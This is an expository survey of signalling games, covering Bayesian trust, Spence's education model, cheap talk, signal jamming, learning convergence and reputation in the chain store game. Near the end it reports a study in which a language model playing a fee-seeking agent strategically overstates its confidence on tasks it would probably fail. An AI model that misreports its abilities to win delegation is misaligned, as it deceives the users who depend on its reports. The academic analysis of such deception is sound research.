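# How agents influence each other's beliefs and choices through visible actions

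## How a visible action changes what others believe and do

Agents learn about each other partly by watching. An agent that knows others can see it may choose its actions to influence what they believe, and so what they do next. A firm may cut its prices to make a rival think the market is poor. A poker player may bet heavily on a weak hand so that the others fold. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study this influence with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) credits the philosopher David Lewis with introducing signalling games in 1969, before the economist Michael Spence applied the idea to education and the biologist Amotz Zahavi applied it to animal displays.

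The same influence between two AI systems can help them settle into cooperation or let one exploit the other. The outcome depends a good deal on what the observer knows about the agent it is watching.

### From action to response

The acting agent knows something about itself that the observer does not, such as its goals, its costs, or its role in a group. Game theorists call this hidden fact the agent's type. Before seeing the agent act, the observer has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each type. After seeing the action, the observer updates these probabilities to form a posterior. It then chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given its updated beliefs. Because that response affects the acting agent's own payoff, the acting agent has a reason to care what the observer believes.

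In economics a type is often an ability or a cost, but for software it can be an entire way of behaving. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, a 2015 paper on interaction between artificial agents, treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and outputs the next action. The observer hypothesises a set of these programs and compares their predictions with what the other agent did.

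### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that an agent is cooperative and a 0.5 probability that it is selfish. Cooperative agents help 90% of the time and selfish agents 30%. The observer must soon decide whether to trust the agent. The observer gains 2 by trusting a cooperative agent, loses 3 by trusting a selfish one, and gets 0 by refusing. On average, trusting is therefore better than refusing only if the observer's probability that the agent is cooperative is above 0.6.

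After the observer sees the agent help once, Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief that the agent is cooperative. This equals the probability that the agent is cooperative and helps, divided by the total probability of seeing help.

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The observer's belief is now above 0.6, so the observer trusts the agent. If the agent had not helped, the same calculation would have given 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, and the observer would have refused.

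If selfish agents notice that one helpful act earns trust, they may start helping 90% of the time too. If observers know about this change, their belief that an agent is cooperative after seeing it help is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, the same as before the act. Observers then learn nothing from help and trust nobody, including the cooperative agents. The table adds an intermediate case.

| How often selfish agents help | Belief after help | Belief after no help | Chance of seeing help | Observer's average payoff |
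|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |

In every row, the beliefs average out to the prior. In the top row, 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in *Bayesian Persuasion* that Bayes' rule fixes this average but puts no other limit on the posteriors. In their example, a prosecutor can make a perfectly rational judge convict more often by choosing how to gather and present evidence. Selfish agents who help 60% of the time do something similar. They lower the observer's belief after help to the minimum that still justifies trust. This gets them as much trust as a Bayesian observer can give, and it leaves the observer with no gain from watching.

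Would agents actually stop at 60%? The usual way to answer is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. As Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines it, the acting agent's strategy is a best response to the observer's, the observer's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the acting agent's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. (It does not apply to an action that no type ever takes, since the formula then divides zero by zero. Game theorists have to settle such beliefs in some other way, and many games have several equilibria as a result.)

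Suppose a selfish agent loses 1 by helping and gains 4 if the observer then trusts it, while cooperative agents still help 90% of the time. Selfish agents would not keep helping only 30% of the time, because observers would trust helpers and each selfish agent would net 3 by helping. They would not always help either, because the observer's belief that a helper is cooperative would drop to about 0.47, and nobody would trust helpers. In the only equilibrium, selfish agents help 60% of the time, which leaves observers indifferent between trusting a helper and not. Observers trust a helper one time in four, so a selfish agent's expected gain from being trusted equals what it loses by helping.

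Game theorists call an equilibrium separating if different types act differently, so the observer can tell them apart, and pooling if all types act alike, so the observer cannot. The 60% equilibrium is neither, because the action only partly reveals the agent's type. An agent can benefit from what others infer from its behaviour, but the more agents do this, the less others can infer.

### Types, predictions and learned strategies

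An action can also influence an observer that is certain of the acting agent's type, by changing what the observer expects the agent to do next. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) study such actions in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*. In their opening example, two players each choose between two options, and neither has private information. If they coordinate on one option, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 1. If they coordinate on the other, the payoffs are reversed. Otherwise, both get 0.

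Before the two players choose, player 1 can destroy 2 units of her own payoff in full view of player 2. If she did this and then aimed for the outcome that pays her 1, she would end up with −1 at best, when she could have had at least 0 by destroying nothing. So if player 2 sees her destroy the 2 units, he can conclude that she is aiming for the outcome that pays her 5. He goes along with it, and she ends up with 3. Because she could have secured 3 that way, player 2 should draw the same conclusion when she destroys nothing, since her other option would pay her at most 1. Having the option to destroy some of her payoff therefore gets her the full 5, even though she doesn't use it.

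This kind of influence is fragile. If player 2 can also destroy some of his own payoff, he can answer her signal with one of his own, and the conclusion no longer follows. Ben-Porath and Dekel find that signals about an agent's type (a hidden fact about the agent) do not have this weakness. Unlike a plan, a type does not change in response to what the other player does.

An agent can control others' predictions of its actions more firmly by removing its own freedom to do anything else. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) illustrates this with the game below, where each cell lists the acting agent's payoff first.

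| | Observer plays L | Observer plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Acting agent plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U gives the acting agent a higher payoff than D whatever the observer does, so the observer expects U and plays L, and each gets 1. But if the acting agent can visibly bind itself to D before the observer chooses, the observer's best response is R, and the acting agent gets 2. It can do better by binding itself to a random mixture. If it plays U with 49% probability and D with 51%, R remains the observer's best response and the acting agent averages 2.49. As the mixture approaches half and half, the payoff approaches 2.5. This limit is the Stackelberg payoff, the most an agent can get by visibly committing to a strategy when the other agent best-responds to it. Conitzer notes that merely announcing D achieves nothing, because the observer knows the acting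 agent would gain 1 by switching to U afterwards.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report, describes the ability of AI systems to make credible commitments as "dual-use". In the report's example, a system becomes more trustworthy by committing to erase any private information it receives. The same ability would presumably let a system make credible threats.

A player with no way to bind itself to an action may get the same effect by repeating the action, because the observer learns a strategy in response. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) take a game with the same structure as Conitzer's and let two players repeat it. If the row player keeps choosing the option that looks better in any single round, the column player adapts, and they settle at payoffs of 2 and 1. If the row player keeps choosing the option that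 looks worse, the column player adapts to that instead, and both do better, with payoffs of 3 and 2. Shoham et al. write that in such a setting "one cannot separate learning from teaching".

What the teaching changes depends on how the observer learns. Some learners keep a model of the other player. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, the learner treats the frequencies of the other player's past moves as probabilities. After seeing rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper, it expects rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.2. Other learners keep no such model and adjust their own strategy towards whatever has earned high rewards. Such a learner has no beliefs about the acting agent to change, but the agent can still influence its strategy by changing which of the learner's actions earn high rewards.

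*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) considers learning rules that lead to a Nash equilibrium (strategies that are best responses to each other) without using the other player's payoffs. A player whose opponent uses such a rule has an incentive to teach the opponent and so secure at least the Stackelberg payoff.

### Revealing, hiding and misleading

Honest influence and manipulation can both serve an agent's interests. The agent can make its goal plain to a partner or keep several goals plausible to an adversary. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, a 2018 paper on automated planning, uses the same method for both. It defines the observer's belief as the set of situations still consistent with what the observer has seen. The planner then looks for a series of actions that leaves the observer with the belief the planner wants.

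An agent can benefit from telling the truth. In the worked example, a cooperative agent gains trust by helping, because its help makes the observer's belief more accurate. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, a 2026 paper, treats truthful disclosure as a form of manipulation. A player truthfully reveals some of its own future actions, chosen for its own advantage, to shrink the set of outcomes its opponent will consider.

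Agents benefit from hiding their type when the observer's prior is already favourable. In the example above, selfish agents gained nothing by copying the cooperative ones because the observer's belief started at 0.5 and stayed there. If it had started at 0.7, it would also have stayed there, and the observer would have trusted everyone.

Sobel applies the word "deception" to actions as well as statements. Roughly, an agent deceives an observer if it could have done something else that would have left the observer's beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose an observer's initial belief that an agent is cooperative is 0.5, and that cooperative agents help 90% of the time and selfish agents 30%. If a selfish agent helps, the belief rises to 0.75, whereas a refusal would have lowered it to 0.125. Helping is therefore deceptive, even though the observer has reasoned correctly and its beliefs are right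 on average. Poker bluffs work on rational opponents in the same way, since large bets do tend to go with good hands. If both types help 90% of the time, the belief stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, so there is no deception by this test. There is also none in a separating equilibrium, where the observer always learns the truth.

Other deceptions depend on the observer knowing too little about how others behave. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models agents with only coarse knowledge of their opponents' strategies. An earlier version, *Towards a theory of deception*, describes this as knowing the average behaviour over groups of situations. Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose selfish agents help 30% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when someone is deciding whether to trust them. If an observer knows only the overall figure, its belief will move to 0.75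 after a helpful act, when it should be 0.5. The observer will then trust the agent and lose an average of 0.45 per encounter.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on cooperation uses one small game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same time.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

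A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, earning 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Trusting the other player does not solve the problem, because in a single round an observer that is certain its partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting. Visibly committing to one move does not help either. The other player defects whichever move it is, so a player bound to cooperate gets 0 and a player bound to defect gets 1. If anything, an agent that convinces others it will always cooperate encourages them to exploit it.

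When players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become the observer's best choice if it comes to believe that its partner's cooperation depends on its own. The standard example of such a partner is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, alternating between defection and cooperation averages 2.5, and constant cooperation earns 3 every round. In a long enough interaction, an observer that recognises tit-for-tat therefore does best to cooperate. To recognise it, the observer has to see how its partner responds to defection as well as to cooperation, because while both sides cooperate, tit-for-tat behaves exactly like an agent that always cooperates.

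## Costly actions that signal a hidden type

In the trust example, selfish agents could pass for cooperative ones because helping lowered their payoff by 1 and being trusted raised it by 4. If helping had lowered it by more than 4, they would have refused, and observers could have treated help as proof of a cooperative type. An observer would then have averaged 0.9 per encounter instead of 0. An action can therefore reveal an agent's type if agents of other types would lose more than they gained by copying it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who cannot see how able a worker is.

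### A job market with two types of worker

An employer learns how productive a worker is only some time after hiring, so it has to judge applicants by characteristics such as education, age and work history. Spence uses "signals" for the characteristics a worker can change at some cost and "indices" for those a worker can't change. The employer offers each applicant a wage equal to the productivity it expects from someone with those characteristics. Once it learns how productive its recruits are, it adjusts its expectations for the next group. In equilibrium, the workers who respond to the wages are as productive as the employer expected, so its expectations stay the same.

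In Spence's example, low-type workers are worth 1 to the employer and high-type workers are worth 2. A unit of education costs a low type 1 and a high type 0.5, in money, time and effort. Education does not affect productivity. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is a high type and everyone else is a low type. Getting some education but less than y*, or more than y*, would add costs without raising the wage, so each worker chooses between no education and exactly y* units.

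| | No education | y* units of education |
|---|---|---|
| Low type | 1 | 2 − y* |
| High type | 1 | 2 − y*/2 |

Low types skip the education if the threshold y* is above 1 unit, and high types get it if y* is below 2, so any threshold between 1 and 2 confirms the employer's belief. At 1.2 units, for instance, the education would cost a low type 1.2 and a high type 0.6, and either would gain a wage rise of 1.

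More generally, let G be the gain from passing for a high type, and let the signal cost low types a per unit and high types b per unit. The types separate if

G/a < y* < G/b.

If the two costs are equal, no level of the signal satisfies both conditions. Neither condition depends on the proportion of high types, so the same thresholds work whether high types are rare or common.

A difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work, but not always enough. Spence imagines education that comes only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit does not keep low types out, because they break even on it. Three units would cost a high type 1.5 for a gain of only 1. The cost also has to vary with the trait the observer cares about. A qualification that is easier for quick learners is evidence of how fast a worker learns, but may not be evidence of honesty.

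### What separation costs

The employer learns as much at a threshold of 1.1 as at 1.9, but the higher threshold costs each high type another 0.4. The lowest threshold that separates the two types is 1 unit, if low types stay out when they are indifferent. High types then net 1.5 and low types get 1.

If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average productivity, which is 1 plus the proportion of high types. Low types would always prefer this. High types would prefer it too if they made up more than half of the population. If 80% of workers were high types, everyone would earn 1.8 without signalling, but with signalling each high type ends up with 1.5 after spending 0.5 on education. No high type can do better by skipping education alone, because the employer would then pay them 1. Spence remarks that nobody in the example is behaving irrationally, and that workers might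 gain by agreeing as a group to stop signalling.

He also concedes that sorting can benefit society by putting people in the right jobs, but his example leaves this out. The employer in his example hires everyone and pays what it expects to get from them, so information only changes how much each worker earns. In the trust example, the observer could refuse to deal with selfish agents and avoid a loss of 3. A costly signal is worth more when the observer would act differently after seeing it.

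Indices such as sex also matter, even when they are unrelated to ability. In Spence's example, men and women have the same mix of abilities and the same costs of education, but the employer can tell them apart and so can set a different education threshold for each. If the threshold is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, high-ability men net 1.45 and high-ability women net 1.05. The employer's experience confirms its beliefs about both groups, so it has no reason to change either threshold.

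### Equilibria that reveal less

The same job market has equilibria in which education reveals nothing. Suppose half the workers are high types, and the employer thinks 1.5 or more units of education prove that a worker is a high type, while anything less is uninformative. A high type would net 1.25 by getting 1.5 units of education, but 1.5 by getting none. Nobody gets any education, and everyone earns 1.5.

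Workers can also pool on a positive amount of education. If the employer assumes anyone with less than 0.4 units is a low type, and treats 0.4 or more as uninformative, every worker buys 0.4 units to avoid a wage of 1. Because everyone meets the requirement, the employer learns nothing from it. Spence points out that such requirements can persist even when education costs both types the same.

In a partly separating equilibrium, some low types send the same signal as the high types and the rest do not. Suppose all the high types and a quarter of the low types acquire 0.8 units. The proportion of high types among workers with 0.8 units is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8, so the employer pays them 1.8. A low type nets 1 with or without the units, so it has no reason to change, and a high type nets 1.4.

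| Equilibrium, with half the workers high types | Who buys education | Probability of a high type after that education | Low type nets | High type nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling on none | Nobody | No data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pooling on 0.4 units | Everyone | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Partly separating at 0.8 units | All high types, a quarter of low types | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Separating at 1 unit | High types | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
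| Separating at 1.5 units | High types | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |

### Beliefs about actions that nobody takes

Each of these equilibria depends on what the employer would think of a worker who did something unexpected. When the types separate at 1.5 units, a high type could save money by stopping at 1.2, but the employer would believe that worker was a low type. This belief is hard to defend, but neither experience nor Bayes' rule can correct it because no worker ever chooses 1.2 units.

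*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (Cho and Kreps, 1987) proposed restrictions on such beliefs, the best known of which is the intuitive criterion. Alexander Wolitzky's lecture notes on signalling games (2024) describe it roughly as follows. When an observer sees an action that nobody takes in equilibrium, the observer should give probability zero to any type that could not gain from it, compared with what that type gets in equilibrium, even if the observer responded in the way that type would like best. The equilibrium fails the test if a remaining type would then be sure to gain by taking the action.

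With separation at 1.5 units, low types get 1, so they could not gain from buying more than 1 unit, even at a wage of 2. An employer who sees 1.01 units should therefore conclude that the worker is a high type. High types would then buy 1.01 units and net 1.495 instead of 1.25, so the equilibrium fails. The partly separating equilibrium fails for the same reason, since high types net only 1.4 in it. When everyone pools on no education, low types get 1.5 and could not gain from buying more than 0.5 units, so a high type can buy 0.51 units and net 1.745. Pooling on 0.4 units fails in a similar way, which leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least education.

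This is less attractive when 80% of workers are high types. If nobody buys education, all workers earn 1.8. The criterion rejects this outcome because low types could not gain from buying more than 0.2 units, so a high type could buy 0.21, prove its type and net 1.895. It then selects the separating equilibrium, which pays high types 1.5 and low types 1. But if all the high types bought 0.21 units, the employer would infer that workers with no education were low types and pay them 1. Low types would then want to buy 0.21 units as well, and the employer could no longer use education to identify high types. The argument changes the employer's belief about workers who deviate without updating its belief about the rest.

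Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*, argue that some of these tests have problematic logical foundations, and propose another called undefeated equilibrium. Roughly, an unused action counts as evidence for certain types only if those types take it and do better in some other equilibrium. Pooling on no education passes this test when 80% are high types, because no other equilibrium gives the high types a payoff above 1.8.

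People seem to behave more in line with the second test, undefeated equilibrium. In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) ran experiments about a firm that knows more than an outside investor. Undefeated equilibrium predicted choices better than the intuitive criterion, which predicted them poorly.

The intuitive criterion is also much weaker with more than two types. Suppose workers are worth 1, 2 or 3 to an employer, and a unit of education costs them 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. In one equilibrium, workers worth 3 buy 3 units and net 2, while workers worth 1 and 2, who are equally numerous, buy nothing and earn 1.5. To distinguish themselves from workers worth 1, workers worth 2 would have to buy more than 1.5 units, because a worker worth 1 could gain from buying any smaller amount if the employer mistook them for a worker worth 3. Workers worth 2 could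 then only be sure of a wage of 2, which would leave them with less than 1.25 after the cost of education. They do better by buying nothing and earning 1.5, so the equilibrium satisfies the criterion.

A stricter test, D1, from 1987 work by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, does reject it. At 0.5 units, a worker worth 1 needs a wage of 2 to be no worse off, and a worker worth 2 needs only 1.75. Any wage that tempts the first worker would tempt the second even more, so the employer should rule out the first. The worker worth 2 can then buy 0.5 units and net at least 1.75. Wolitzky notes that in Spence's game, D1 selects the separating equilibrium with the least education for any number of types.

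Another way to deal with strange beliefs is to assume that looking at what agents do takes effort. Wolitzky describes a result of this kind by Tommaso Denti, using a well-known game about breakfast. Nine agents in ten are strong and prefer beer, the rest are weak and prefer quiche, and an observer wants to fight only agents that are probably weak. In the standard game, everyone may end up eating quiche because the observer would fight anyone who drank beer. If looking takes effort, the observer won't check when everyone is expected to eat quiche, so the threat disappears. Everyone drinking beer is not quite stable either, because the observer would stop looking and weak agents would go back to quiche. In the remaining equilibrium, weak agents drink beer most of the time, and the observer looks just carefully enough to keep them doing so. The less effort looking takes, the closer weak agents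 come to always drinking beer.

### Words that cost nothing

If workers could just tell the employer that they were high types, low types would claim it too. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and doesn't commit the sender to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things, and that it carries less as their interests diverge.

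In a standard model of advice, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The observer wants to choose an action as close as possible to the number, while the adviser wants an action 0.1 above it. If the observer believed exact reports, the adviser would always add 0.1. But the adviser can credibly say whether the number is below or above 0.3. The observer then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows the number is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so advisers with lower numbers prefer to say "below" and those with higher numbers prefer to say "above". With this bias, the adviser can't credibly divide the range any more finely. If the adviser wants the action to be 0.25 or more above the number, the observer learns nothing from what the adviser says.

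Language models respond to promises to cooperate in repeated play, although in a single prisoner's dilemma such a promise should achieve nothing, since both players gain by defecting whatever they have said. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In half of the runs, each model sent its partner one sentence before every round. The models changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time with messages, compared with 63.8% without them. Messages also raised joint cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

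Much of this improvement may have come from the models switching actions less often. Without messages, the Qwen model switched every round in 91.5% of its runs, even in games where one option was always better, and the Granite model did so nearly as often. Messages cut switching by 83 and 74 percentage points in these two models but by only 14 and 8 in the other two, Gemma and Falcon. Lorè and colleagues also found that messages made play less stable in five of 96 combinations of model, game and story. The messages did not have to be believable promises to have these effects. In Qwen, part of the effect was that the model chose its actions less randomly.

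A sender who is paid for being believed has a reason to mislead. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that reports how confident it is about a task to a user, who then delegates the task for a fee or does it herself. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low. Some agents are honest, and others want only the fees. The user must delegate the task to find out whether the agent would succeed. Reports carry no direct penalty, but if the agent fails, the user may not delegate the next task to it.

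In the two-period version, honest reporting by fee-seeking agents is never an equilibrium. If the user expected them to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so they could exaggerate without risk and would do so. When the user's trust would survive a failure, they always claim high confidence. When one failure would end it, they always claim high confidence only if the weight on the present fee, divided by the weight on the next one, exceeds the probability that the task fails. Otherwise they exaggerate some of the time. They may also understate their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

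Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, which is less than the theory predicts. In cases where a payoff-maximising agent would always exaggerate, the model did so about 72% of the time. It seems to have been too pessimistic about the user, estimating about a 0.68 chance that she would delegate after a confident report when she was certain to.

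The model also exaggerated on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances. It was already overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly, and this rose to 19 in the game. When asked directly, its confidence was 0.285 higher on questions it got right than on those it got wrong. This difference shrank to 0.139 in the game, so a user could learn less from its reports. The researchers calculate from the model's behaviour in the simpler task that a trusting user would lose 68% of the gains that an honest agent would have brought her. Most of this loss, 71%, would remain even if she knew exactly how the model distorted its reports, because she could avoid bad delegations but could not recover the information missing from the reports.

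### Signal jamming

Sometimes the observer sees only a result, which depends on the agent's ability, effort and luck. The agent can then secretly improve the result to look better than it is. Economists call this signal jamming. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole applied the idea in 1986 to a firm that secretly cuts its prices so that a new rival earns little and concludes that the market is poor. The rival knows the firm has this motive and allows for it when interpreting its own low profits. Yet the firm cannot go back to normal prices, because the rival would then earn more than it expected and think the market better than it is.

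Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, published in 1999, makes the same logic precise for an employee. In a two-period version, the first result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Unlike Spence's workers, the agent does not know its own ability, so it and the observer start with the same estimate, m. The observer sees a result x but not the effort. If it expects effort e*, it subtracts this from the result and treats the remainder as a noisy measure of ability. Its new estimate is

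(1 − w)m + w(x − e*).

The weight w is larger when ability varies more relative to luck. If ability and luck are normally distributed, w is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the two variances. For example, w is 0.75 when the variance of ability is three times that of luck.

The agent's pay in the second period equals this new estimate. (It makes no effort then, because no later pay depends on it.) One more unit of effort in the first period raises the result by 1, the estimate by w, and the present value of later pay by δw, where δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of pay in the next period. If effort e costs e²/2, the cost of a little more effort is e per unit. The agent therefore increases its effort until

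e = δw = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

The observer can do this calculation too, so it subtracts the expected 0.6, and its estimate is right on average. The agent doesn't fool the observer but still bears an effort cost of 0.18. The table gives the average change in the agent's discounted later pay minus the cost of its effort. It leaves out first-period pay, which the two sides fix in advance.

| | Agent's effort is 0 | Agent's effort is 0.6 |
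|---|---|---|
| Observer expects 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Observer expects 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.18 |

Whatever the observer expects, the agent is 0.18 better off with effort of 0.6 than with none. It would prefer the top left cell, but it could get there only by letting the observer see that it made no effort. If it just stopped trying, the observer would blame the poor result on its ability.

Whether this pressure is harmful depends on what the hidden action does. In Holmström's model, effort is productive, yielding 0.6 units of output at a cost of 0.18, and the agent works even though no contract rewards it for the result. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the firm gives up profit trying to mislead a rival, but the rival is not misled. Arghal and colleagues similarly summarise Holmström as finding that career concerns can help or harm the observer, depending on how well the two sides' interests align.

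The pressure also weakens as the observer learns. After one result, the observer is less uncertain about the agent's ability and gives the next result a weight of about 0.43 instead of 0.75. An agent with one more period of pay ahead would then choose effort of about 0.34.

All this assumes that the observer knows the agent's incentives. If the observer expected no effort but the agent made an effort of 0.6, the observer would overestimate the agent's ability by 0.45 on average.

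### Which equilibria learning agents reach

The agents so far have worked out their best responses, but software agents often learn by repeatedly adjusting their behaviour in whatever direction raises their payoff. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four such methods. Most of their games had two types, two signals and two responses. They ran each method 50 times from starting points near an equilibrium and 50 times from random ones.

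The most important factor was whether the equilibrium was strict, meaning that every type would lose by changing its signal and the observer would lose by changing its response. In games with a single strict equilibrium, whether separating or pooling, practically every run reached it, usually within about 20 rounds. The researchers prove part of this result, showing that two standard families of learning methods lead both sides to a strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

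The researchers could not prove as much for starting points further away, even in a very simple game. Each type earns 1.5 for sending its own signal and another 1 if the observer identifies it correctly, and the observer earns 1 for a correct identification. Suppose each type starts by sending the other's signal, and the observer has learned to read the swapped code. The types would gain 0.5 by switching to their own signals, but the observer would lose 1 by switching to the honest reading before they do. The observer's incentive to stay away from the honest equilibrium is therefore stronger than the types' incentive to move towards it, which violates the condition mathematicians usually use to prove convergence. For games like this one, where each type prefers its own signal whatever the observer does, the researchers prove the weaker result that certain regret-minimising methods bring average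 play to the honest equilibrium from any starting point.

One of the games is modelled on Spence's. A high wage is worth 2 more than a low one, signalling reduces a low type's payoff by 3 and a high type's by 1, and 60% of senders are high types. The types can separate, or they can pool on not signalling, in which case the observer pays everyone the high wage because most senders are high types. All four methods reached one of these equilibria in every run, and the starting point determined which. Sahitaj and colleagues count either as a success, so their figures do not show that learning favours the informative outcome. Learners also do not necessarily avoid the waste in Spence's model. When there were two separating equilibria and one was better for the sender, the starting point again determined which one they reached.

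Learning was less reliable in a game with several pooling equilibria. Three of the methods reached an equilibrium in only about half of the runs that started near one of these equilibria, compared with more than 80% of the runs that started at random points.

The clearest failures came in a game whose only equilibrium is partly separating. An established firm either undercuts a rival or accommodates it, and 40% of firms always undercut. In equilibrium, the other firms undercut two times in three, and a rival that sees undercutting stays in the market two times in three. Three of the four methods never settled at this equilibrium, even from nearby starting points. The fourth, an "optimistic" method, converged in every run. It takes an extra step on the assumption that the next adjustment will resemble the last one.

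A likely reason is that each side's mix of actions only makes the other side indifferent between its options. In the trust example, selfish agents help 60% of the time in equilibrium. If they help slightly more often, observers do better by refusing to trust helpers. Helping then no longer benefits selfish agents, so they help less, and observers start to trust again. Simple learners can repeat this cycle indefinitely, so how much a helpful act reveals keeps changing.

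More types make the problem harder. With four types, the optimistic method still converged from nearby starting points, but its median run took almost 10,000 steps, compared with about 40 with two types. From random starting points, 18% of its runs did not converge within 12,000 steps. The other three methods again never converged.

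## Building a reputation over repeated play

In Spence's model, workers buy their education before a single employer sets a single wage. When an agent deals with many observers in turn, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones, it can accept a loss now to change how the later ones respond. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour.

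### The chain store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten described the standard example in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide one after another whether to enter, and each can see what happened in the earlier towns. When a competitor enters, the chain store can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war. The payoffs below fit the version of the game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

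| | Competitor's payoff | Chain store's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, chain store accommodates | 0.5 | 0 |
| Competitor enters, chain store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

The chain store would like a reputation for fighting, since a price war costs it only 1 and each competitor it scares off is worth 2. But once a competitor enters the last town, there is nobody left to scare off, so the chain store will accommodate. The last competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before. Fighting in the 19th town therefore cannot keep the last competitor out, so the chain store accommodates there too, and the 19th competitor also enters. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters and the chain store never fights and earns nothing.

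Selten himself thought that a real chain store would fight early on and that the competitors would take notice. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, asks what the 101st competitor should do if the chain store has fought the first 100. By Selten's argument, it should enter, fully confident that the chain store will accommodate it, even though that prediction has failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts trace the problem to common knowledge. Everyone knows that accommodating is more profitable for the chain store, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The competitors consider only one type of chain store possible, so they cannot treat a fight as evidence of another type.

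### A small chance that the incumbent likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson add the assumption that competitors see a small probability that the incumbent chain store is a fighter, which prefers a price war to sharing a market. Otherwise it is ordinary and has the payoffs in the table. Milgrom and Roberts obtain a similar result by letting competitors suspect that the incumbent follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. Game theorists use the term "commitment type" for a type that follows one fixed strategy regardless of its payoffs.

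Suppose competitors initially assign a probability of 0.1 to the incumbent being a fighter. If the incumbent accommodates even once, the competitors conclude that it is ordinary, and all those remaining enter. An ordinary incumbent therefore has a reason to fight while enough markets remain to protect.

A competitor breaks even by entering if the chance of a fight is 0.5. Kreps and Wilson show that, with n markets left including the current one, a competitor stays out if its belief that the incumbent is a fighter is above 0.5ⁿ, and enters if it is below. A competitor with a belief of 0.1 therefore stays out with four markets left, when the threshold is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and enters with three left, when it is 0.5³ = 0.125. The table shows play as long as the incumbent has never accommodated, and the last two rows assume that it fought in each of the preceding markets.

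| Markets left | Belief in a fighter | Competitor | Ordinary incumbent's chance of fighting an entrant | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.1 | Stays out | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Stays out | 7/9 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.1 | Enters | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Enters half the time | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Enters half the time | 0 | No later market |

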